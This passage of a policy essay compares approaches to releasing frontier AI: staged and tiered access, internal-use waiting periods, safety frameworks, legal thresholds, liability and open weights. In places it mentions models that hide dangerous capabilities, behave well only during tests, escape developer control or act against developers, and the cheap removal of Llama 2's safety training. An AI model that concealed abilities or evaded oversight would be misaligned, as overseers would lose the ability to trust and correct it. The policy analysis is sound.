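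Anthropic gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, for defensive work. The Decoder lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic added more than 40 other organisations so they could scan critical software. It warned partners not to leave the model unsupervised where its actions could do hard-to-reverse harm.

This stage was meant to collect evidence, but Anthropic also wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, as Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Access restricted for that second purpose should widen once maintainers have fixed enough of the flaws. Harmless use by trusted partners, however extensive, cannot show whether they have.

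Anthropic published plenty of evidence for restricting access. InfoQ (2026) notes that it released a system card, which describes the model's tests and behaviour, and a risk report. Some commenters still suspected marketing and brought up GPT-2. Anthropic's conditions for widening access were much vaguer. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model and then make Mythos-class models widely available. As The Decoder reports it, the plan gave the order of steps but no pass mark, such as the share of attack requests that the safeguards had to stop.

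On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, although US export controls soon interrupted its deployment. The model was of the same class as the one Anthropic had withheld in April, and the main stated difference was its safeguards, which passed some requests to a weaker model. Without a pass mark, outsiders couldn't judge whether those safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic has since kept some users at different stages. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, which anyone can use, declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or hands them to another model. Mythos answers more of them, but only for vetted defenders and researchers. A stage can therefore be permanent for one group of users instead of a phase that everyone passes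 through.

Anthropic has also restricted access again for newer models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused their general release so that safety and security measures could keep up, and had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend this delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. Anthropic will therefore judge its own progress by a standard that is hard for anyone else to check.

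### Three tiers of access

Toh and Jain turn the stages into three permanent tiers. Tier 1, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone can download and use anonymously. Tier 2, for exploration, covers more capable models for research and business, and users face more registration and monitoring as capability rises. Tier 3 covers frontier models, which only vetted organisations may use. The provider records every use and does not publish the weights.

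An assessor scores each system from 1 to 3 on four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combination of its declared use and its demonstrated safety. The highest score decides the tier:

T = max(capability, autonomy, domain, use and safety)

Suppose the dosing agent scores 2 for capability. If a doctor confirms each dose, it scores low on Toh and Jain's autonomy scale, which runs from 0 to 4. If it adjusts doses by itself for weeks, it reaches level 3. Toh and Jain say that levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even when its capability alone would put it in Tier 2. Averaging the four scores would hide the high autonomy score, because low scores on the other axes would offset it.

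The safety part of the fourth axis is a condition for wider access. If a developer hasn't yet shown that a system is as safe as its tier requires, the system gets the narrowest access within that tier, or moves up a tier until the developer supplies the evidence. Toh and Jain would rather have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, run this process than let developers grade themselves.

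Toh and Jain would keep frontier weights private so that a release can be reversed. One study they cite is by Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Testers who approve a model before its weights are published therefore learn little about the copies that other people will modify, and the developer can't recall those copies. Toh and Jain accept that some weights will leak, that some developers will publish anyway, and that their tiers concentrate capability among fewer people.

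The highest-score rule is simple and cautious but crude. A system that scores 2 on every axis ends up in the same tier as one that scores 2 on one axis and 1 on the rest, though the first is probably more dangerous. For anyone who wants to limit deployment to demonstrated benefit, the larger problem is that none of the axes measures benefit, so an autonomous dosing agent would get the same score whether it saved hundreds of lives or none.

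### Waiting before internal use

A developer's own staff use a model before the public does. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A check at public release therefore comes too late for some risks. METR, which tests frontier models, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that before release, employees could misuse a model, a thief could steal its weights, or the model could act against its developer's intentions. It wants developers to manage these risks throughout a model's development.

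Many recent proposals focus on one internal use, AI research and development, in which a model helps build its successors. The fear is that a flawed model could pass its flaws on to them, and that each generation could speed up development of the next until people can no longer keep track. A waiting period delays the use of a newly trained model for this work.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal, a law covering checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. The developer would send an auditor a hash of a checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, so that no one could later swap in a different version unnoticed. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because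 problems with long tasks, memory or large groups of agents take longer to find.

The rule would apply to a model family once one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. Engineers could keep training during the wait. If the wait also blocked training, annawang argues, developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a model already doing damage.

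The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a much longer lag. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would let companies use a model for AI research only after perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) contrasts such a lag with a freeze, which bars any model above a chosen capability level from AI research. Under a lag, the permitted level rises as models age. Overall, elifland and romeo find the lag and the freeze about as good as, or slightly worse than, a cap on the computing power that companies devote to improving their models. Ideally, they would combine a cap with either a lag or a freeze.

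Anthropic's chief executive has adopted a milder version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation that include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will start with 14 days, which The Straits Times attributes partly to commercial pressure.

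These waits would slow AI progress only modestly, since staff would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The two estimates are not independent support, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the figures are.

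A 14-day testing period is short but not unusual. miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that METR had 12 days to test OpenAI's o1-mini, six for o1-preview and seven for an early version of GPT-4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to 20 business days, or about four weeks.

A waiting period alone won't stop a model that fails its tests, because the period ends whatever the results. Amodei's plan addresses this separately by letting the government block training, internal use or release when a model poses an unacceptable risk to the public.

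### Whether the public should come last

Staged rollouts usually start with the developer's staff, move to selected partners and reach the public last. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay in the AI Futures Project's notes, argues that this order can be dangerous. If a developer delays only the public release, it keeps using its best model to build a better one, which widens the gap between its models and what everyone else has. A misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from what people intended, could then shape its successors before outsiders had seen it, and the decision about public release might come too late to make a difference.

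The essay tentatively advises against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, it would require public release before the developer may use them for that research. On this view, a programme for selected partners, such as Glasswing, misses most of the benefit of public release because far fewer people find out what the model can do.

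The essay acknowledges that public release gives criminals access too, and that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Rivals could also use the model to speed up their own research, which the essay calls plausibly the biggest drawback of release.

The argument is weak for the dosing agent, which doesn't build its own successors. It is much stronger for a frontier model, where a few hundred engineers may be riskier first users than a million people asking for recipes. By this reasoning, Anthropic's November measures work against each other. The 14-day wait slows the company's internal use of new models, while the pause on general release keeps those models from the public for longer.

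## The view that only high-risk systems should be limited

Most people use AI for tasks that can't do much damage. If a chatbot shortens a letter badly, the user can rewrite it. Supporters of the high-risk view would therefore restrict only systems above a fixed threshold of danger or capability. Developers could release all other systems to everyone at once without first demonstrating a benefit.

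### The case for leaving most uses alone

Regulators can thoroughly review only a limited number of systems. Suppose companies propose 10,000 new uses of AI in a year, 100 of them dangerous, and a regulator has the staff for 600 thorough reviews. If every use needs a review, the regulator will find about six of the dangerous ones and keep 9,400 applicants waiting. If a quick screening test flags 90% of the dangerous uses and 5% of the harmless ones, the regulator has 585 to review, 90 of them dangerous. The other 9,415 can start immediately, including ten dangerous ones that the test missed.

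Users are also often better judges of benefit than officials. A translator knows within a day whether a model saves her time, and she can stop paying if it doesn't. An official would need a study to find out, and the average result might not apply to her. People also find good uses that no developer would have thought to list in an application for approval.

This argument holds only when the person who chooses a system can see the result and suffers if it is bad. A patient can't tell whether an AI agent has set the right dose of blood thinner, and a job applicant never chose the software that rejected her. A sensible threshold therefore has to depend on both who bears the harm and how large it is.

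### Limits on what regulators can demand

In Europe, the proportionality test gives the high-risk view some legal support, because regulators must justify the safety tests they order. For example, Mougán and colleagues, who include staff from RAND and the EU's AI Office, compare three ways to test whether a criminal could use a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software.

HonestCyberEval is cheap to run. It shows the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws, so a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to be dangerous, but one that succeeds may not be dangerous either. BountyBench more closely matches the conditions in which security experts work, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws, gives the most reliable results and appears to cost the most. Each test can be necessary in the legal sense, because no cheaper test is as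 informative.

Mougán and colleagues suggest that a regulator could start with the cheap test and require a harder one only if the model does well or there are other signs of danger. The developer of a weak model would then spend very little on testing. Mougán and colleagues also give considerable weight to precaution, which favours more testing until evaluators are confident about the risk.

The cheap test probably saves little for the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview could already find and exploit flaws with little help, so a regulator would learn almost nothing new by pointing it to the flawed code. The regulator would have good reason to go straight to the expensive tests for such models.

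### From threat model to release decision

Developers have set many of the existing thresholds themselves, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. A framework starts from a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. For example, someone with a basic science degree might want to grow a dangerous virus but get stuck on a laboratory step that an AI model could explain.

The developer turns this into a capability threshold, such as giving that person meaningful help, and looks for tests that show whether a model has reached it. It might start with written questions, then run a trial in which volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model. Since tests can miss abilities, the developer should set a warning level somewhat below the real threshold.

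If a model crosses a risk threshold, the developer needs safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions and security against theft of the model's weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an "if-then" relationship between a measure of risk and a measure of control. If the controls fall short, the developer should pause development or deployment until they are good enough.

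How good they have to be depends on how much risk the developer will accept. In a simple form:

remaining risk = attempts × added chance of success × deaths per success × (1 − share of attempts stopped)

Suppose 20 people a year would try to make the virus with the model's help, the model raises each one's chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, and a success would kill 10,000 people on average. Without safeguards, the model adds 1,800 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that stop 99% of attempts cut this to 18. If the developer has said it will accept no more than 10 expected deaths a year, it can't release the model until the safeguards stop about 99.5% of attempts. Nobody knows such numbers precisely, but unless the developer states a limit, outsiders can't judge whether 99% is enough.

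The main frameworks differ most in the last step, deciding whether to release a model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A group of safety staff reviews the evidence, but OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

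Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model nears one. Once a model reaches a level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. A company governance body must find the argument adequate before general release.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 under its Responsible Scaling Policy because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping to make weapons. It treated missing evidence as a reason to restrict the model. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop on its own if safeguards weren't ready, partly because rivals would carry on. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine but bind the company less than the promise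 did.

### Outside scores

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score given on each criterion would have received 54% overall, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

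All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, and most kept wide discretion over important steps such as a pause. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

The scores measure what companies promised in writing, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. The criteria also build on SaferAI's own earlier proposal for managing AI risk, and the scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. But vague wording is still a defect in a threshold, because a threshold's main advantage over case-by-case judgement is that everyone knows in advance when it applies.

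Better drafting would fix only part of this problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks. It also reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so many threat models are incomplete from the start.

### What triggers a legal limit

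Laws and proposals differ in what triggers a limit and in who has to prove what.

| Rule | Trigger | What follows | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A listed use, such as hiring, or a regulated product | Safety and documentation duties before sale | The provider, that it meets them |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations, or official designation | Testing, safeguards and incident reports | The provider, that it has dealt with the risk |
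| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | A published framework and incident reports | The state, that the developer broke the law or its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | The state, as in California |
| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court may suspend the model | The government, that the risk exists |
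| Amodei's outline | An unacceptable risk to the public | The government may block training, internal use or release | The developer assesses the risk and the government decides |

The EU's tiers are only partly in force. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, bans on the worst practices have applied since February 2025, transparency rules since August 2026, and a ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026. But the rules for listed high-risk uses, which include hiring, education and credit assessment, don't start until 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives their original start date as 2 August 2026.

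High-risk AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028 to comply. The dosing agent would probably fall in this group, although EU law on medical devices already requires evidence before sale. Systems outside all the tiers have no specific duties under the Act. The EU has set a threshold for ordinary high-risk uses, but at the end of 2026 that threshold doesn't yet bind anyone.

EU authorities have been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ training operations can contest its classification, but the EU puts the burden of proof on the provider. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that the provider must submit evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or poses no systemic risk despite having them.

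Providers can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework, state in advance which systemic risks they would accept, and may go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that judgement.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less demanding. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A vague framework also gives a developer few specific commitments to violate. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The legislature's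 original version would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed the ban.

All these laws use computing power as a first filter because it is easy to measure, but it is a crude filter. Developers keep learning to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models each year unless lawmakers lower it.

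### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

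Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, adds that the first suspension would last 45 days and that outside evaluators, who would need no licence, would grade covered models every 180 days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a suspension might hurt the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

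Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role because the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it. He compared the procedure to emergency action against workplace and chemical hazards, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, unlike mistakes with most of those hazards. He would let the government take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

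Mowshowitz has the stronger case if a needless suspension would cost far less than the catastrophe a suspension could prevent. Suppose a 45-day suspension costs $5 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The suspension is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5%. A judge who required proof that a catastrophe was more likely than not would set the threshold at 50%, which is 100 times as high.

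But the draft requires an imminent risk, and a risk can be imminent without being likely, so much would depend on how judges read "imminent". The rival FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, uses the same term. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which doesn't settle whether the risk must be likely. Cimino's worry about abuse is also reasonable, since US officials have already used export controls to interrupt one model's release. A short automatic suspension followed by a prompt hearing would address much of that worry.

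Anthropic promised revisions, and the outline Amodei published in November goes further. He still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but besides the waiting period he wants compulsory risk assessments, outside audits, and evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access. An "unacceptable" risk also sounds like a lower bar for government action than an imminent catastrophe. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

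### Harm below the threshold

The main objection to thresholds is that they let through systems that harm people without providing a benefit. Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that writes discharge letters. It saves no time, and one letter in 2,000 contains a mistake that harms a patient. A threshold for catastrophic risk would allow the tool because it is far too weak to qualify, but a benefit test would have kept it out.

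Thresholds can also miss harm that builds slowly or occurs in small increments. California's law defines a catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident. If the dosing agent overdosed 200 patients, one at a time, in fifty hospitals, no single incident would come close to meeting that definition. No threshold would stop those hospitals from dismissing their pharmacists one by one, either, until the country had too few left to train new ones.

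For frontier models, the most serious problem is that the tests may be wrong. Stelling and colleagues mention that a model might conceal dangerous capabilities. METR's October 2026 *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

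METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This is a problem for the high-risk view because, if the risk is low only because capability is limited, a low-risk finding becomes less reassuring with each stronger model, just when developers and regulators need the tests most.

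Supporters can reply that other laws deal with the smaller harms. Medical device rules and negligence suits apply whether or not a model crosses a threshold, and a hospital can easily check whether its letter-writing tool saves time. The reply is weaker for harms that build slowly, because nobody can sue a particular company over a national shortage of pharmacists. But regulators could add thresholds for scale. The EU can already consider a model's reach and number of users when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk.

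Unreliable tests are a problem for the benefit-first view as well. A clinical trial of the dosing agent would not expose a model that behaves well only during trials. A threshold rule can specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. When Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 gave unclear results, the company assumed the model was dangerous and added protections. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a model with equally unclear results would stay on the market unless the government could prove the danger in court.

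## The view that AI should be deployed widely and corrected later

Supporters of wide deployment would let developers release AI systems without asking permission, then watch how people use them and deal with harms as they appear. The burden of proof would be on whoever wants to restrict a system. Some base this view on the freedom to experiment, while others think restrictions on AI would fail or leave society less safe.

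### Permissionless innovation

The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends this view on grounds of freedom. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) argues that the default should be "innovation allowed", so that inventors can use a new technology without first getting officials' approval. He says those who want a restriction must make a compelling case that the invention will do serious harm. He thinks society can address other problems later, if they develop at all.

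Thierer's main argument is that people learn by trying things and sometimes failing. He takes this from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who criticised "trial without error", the demand to know how something will turn out before anyone does it. Wildavsky added that if trying new things costs more, people try fewer of them, and existing hazards go on doing harm. In a hospital, those hazards include pharmacists' own dosing mistakes. The economist Joshua Gans has since turned the idea of learning by trial and error into a formal model of AI adoption.

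Thierer would deal with actual harm mostly through general law. In testimony to Congress, *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), he contrasted an American "try-first" approach with a European "regulate-first" one. He asked Congress to stop states from regulating frontier models or requiring bias audits, but states could still punish harmful uses afterwards under their existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws. He was also open to federal rules on transparency and liability.

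Another argument is that advance approval protects large companies. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of a review much more easily than a startup can. AEI also thinks a certificate would create a false sense of security, because even developers with full access to their models can't predict all the ways those models will fail. But unpredictable failures are equally a reason to start with fewer users.

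### How strong precaution defeats itself

Sunstein is a leading critic of strong precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that its main fault is that it is useless, rather than too strict, because it forbids every choice.

The strong form of the precautionary principle would forbid a hospital to switch on the dosing agent, because it might overdose patients. Taken literally, it would also forbid the hospital to leave the agent off, because patients the agent would have saved might die. Sunstein finds the same problem in drug approval, where strict testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market but also keeps good drugs from people who need them.

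People still feel that the rule favours holding back. Sunstein says this is because they notice some risks and overlook others. A fatal overdose caused by a machine would be national news, but one caused by a pharmacist probably wouldn't, so delay looks safe.

The objection is strong against the strict rule but not against milder ones. For example, the European Commission already tells authorities to examine the drawbacks of not acting. The objection also doesn't apply to the benefit test for warfarin, because that test counts the harm on both sides, although patients may still lose something while the trial runs. If a rule forbids every choice, that doesn't support wide deployment any more than it supports a ban.

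In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein himself proposed two narrower precautionary principles. When a harm may be irreversible and regulators don't yet know its size or likelihood, they should pay something to keep the option of preventing it, as the owner of the forest did by waiting. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special care to avoid the worst outcome, even if its probability is unknown. The precautions must not cost too much or create catastrophic risks of their own.

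The second principle faces Sunstein's original objection whenever both choices have a similar worst outcome. Using the dosing agent and delaying it could both kill patients, so a hospital has to estimate how many deaths each would cause. The principle favours holding back a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, because the worst result of release might be millions of deaths, while a three-month delay would usually do far less harm. But if the same model is also the best defence against such an attack, and an enemy will soon have one anyway, delay could be catastrophic too. The dispute then depends on how soon others will catch up and whether attackers or defenders gain more.

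Thierer also accepts some precaution, and notes that governments restrict uranium and bazookas. He writes that precaution might be justified when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Including high probability makes his test much narrower than Sunstein's principle. A disaster that kills 10 million people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year, yet it is not highly probable. Elsewhere in the same chapter Thierer leaves probability out, which suits rare disasters better.

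### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue less from freedom than from how slowly people adopt new technology. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it.

In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations eventually rearrange themselves around them. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. AI does good or harm when somebody uses it, so slow adoption would leave time to notice problems and correct them.

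Access can spread much faster than use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of software from Epic, a medical records company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing some of its predictions reflected what doctors already knew. Failures like this make hospitals careful, but caution had not kept this software away from patients, since hospitals were already using it when researchers measured how badly it performed.

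For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. One example is defending against phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. A model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, so training it to refuse would either block honest users or let criminals through. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work no matter who wrote the message.

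They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. The knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so they expect enforcement to grow steadily harsher and still fail. If everyone depends on the same few models, one flaw also exposes everyone, as when computer worms spread across machines that all ran Windows.

### Replies and concessions

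The journalist Derek Thompson questioned the safety part of this argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He thinks AI develops dangerous abilities that its developers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including keeping some products off the market.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that defenders have coped with superhuman tools before. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption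 now protects online banking.

In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption may protect patients from a bad dosing agent, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using a new model on the day it comes out. The view therefore depends on defences against misuse being ready. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and they call the government's efforts so far underwhelming.

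They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and they consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention. So for the first few months after a dangerous capability appears, they are closer to the supporters of staged access than their rejection of nonproliferation suggests.

They worry most that mild controls will escalate. The export controls on Anthropic's models came a month after they wrote, and the Center for American Progress describes them as part of an emerging system of "de facto licensing". This case fits their warning, though one case can't show that controls always escalate.

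Other critics doubt the comparison with past technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first and still become unlike anything before. *Lab vs. Life*, a more sympathetic analysis, finds that the argument rests mostly on the prediction that there is no fast path to AI capable enough to break the usual pattern, and on people choosing to keep supervising AI closely.

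In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves. They still expect outside obstacles such as regulation and slow-moving institutions to limit the effects. But a developer that uses its newest model to build the next one doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise, so slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection against what happens inside that company.

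### Paying for harm

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, and it works best when harm appears quickly and has a clear cause. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four self-driving car companies and find that the safer ones did better commercially. Waymo leads the market, while Cruise shut down and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety caused the difference. However, four companies is a small sample, and Cruise fell behind partly because regulators suspended its permits.

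Social media is a harder case, because researchers still disagree about how much harm its algorithms do. Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, thinks organisations that build AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm it causes. The proposal in Thierer's book to protect online intermediaries from "punishing liability" would weaken liability further in one area. That may be reasonable for a website that only carries other people's words, but anyone who wants to replace advance permission with remedies after the harm needs strong remedies.

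Even a perfect court can't collect more than a company has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion risks causing a loss of $1,000 billion. If the disaster happens, the company goes bankrupt and pays at most 1% of the loss. What it can expect to pay is:

expected payment = p × min(L, A)

Here p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss and A is the company's assets. Suppose a safeguard would cut this year's probability from 0.2% to 0.1%. On average, that would save society $1 billion but the company only $10 million. If the safeguard costs $100 million, society would gain ten times its cost, but the company would be $90 million worse off for buying it.

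The company also has no financial reason to limit a disaster that is already big enough to bankrupt it. If it reduced the loss from $1 trillion to $100 billion, it would still lose everything. A developer worth $500 billion could pay for half of the larger loss, so liability gives the richest companies a stronger incentive to limit the damage. Liability has the least effect on a small company that adapts someone else's powerful model.

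Compulsory insurance can close part of the gap, because an insurer that has to pay will charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. But insurers also have limited funds and few past AI losses on which to base prices. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool. Together these cover roughly $16 billion per accident, and the law limits the operators' liability to that amount.

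Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk, so the company would pay while it still has money. The remedy works only if a small accident comes before the large one.

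### Finding and fixing faults

Incident reports let every hospital learn from one hospital's accident. They depend on staff recognising the accident and on a clear duty to report it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Institute for Law & AI warns that the EU's reporting duty has important limits, so serious incidents could go unreported unless authorities interpret the law according to its purpose. One example is a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal.

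Repair is fastest when a developer hosts the model, because it can update every user's version at once. Until then the harm continues:

harm before repair = harms per day × (days to notice + days to fix)

Suppose a faulty update to the dosing agent caused ten serious bleeds a day across the country. If hospitals took 20 days to notice and the developer took five more to fix it, 250 patients would bleed. The fix would protect later patients but would not help those 250.

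Automatic limits can shorten the delay. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-speed trading software probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. A hospital could switch off the dosing agent whenever too many patients' clotting results left the safe range. Such a limit would catch sudden harm much better than slow harm, such as bone loss.

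### The case for open weights

Publishing a model's weights is a deliberate way to deploy it widely. A hospital could run a published model on its own computers, keep patient records on site and continue using the same version even if the developer withdrew it from sale.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that open models benefit society by increasing competition and reducing dependence on a few systems that might share a flaw. Outside researchers can study them in a depth otherwise available only to a developer's staff. Open models also help defenders, such as a small company that wants to test its own software, who would never get into a programme like Glasswing. If developers made their models useless for finding flaws, determined attackers could train their own, and defenders would be left with worse tools.

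Kapoor and Narayanan also think secrecy gains little time, because they put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. But a few months can matter a lot to people fixing software. The gap is short partly because other developers keep publishing their weights, so it might grow if governments stopped them. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that stopping them would require licences for new models, with the government deciding what companies and researchers may share.

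They count open release among the policies that help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall published weights, so a government that changed course could restrict only later models.

### What this view would still restrict

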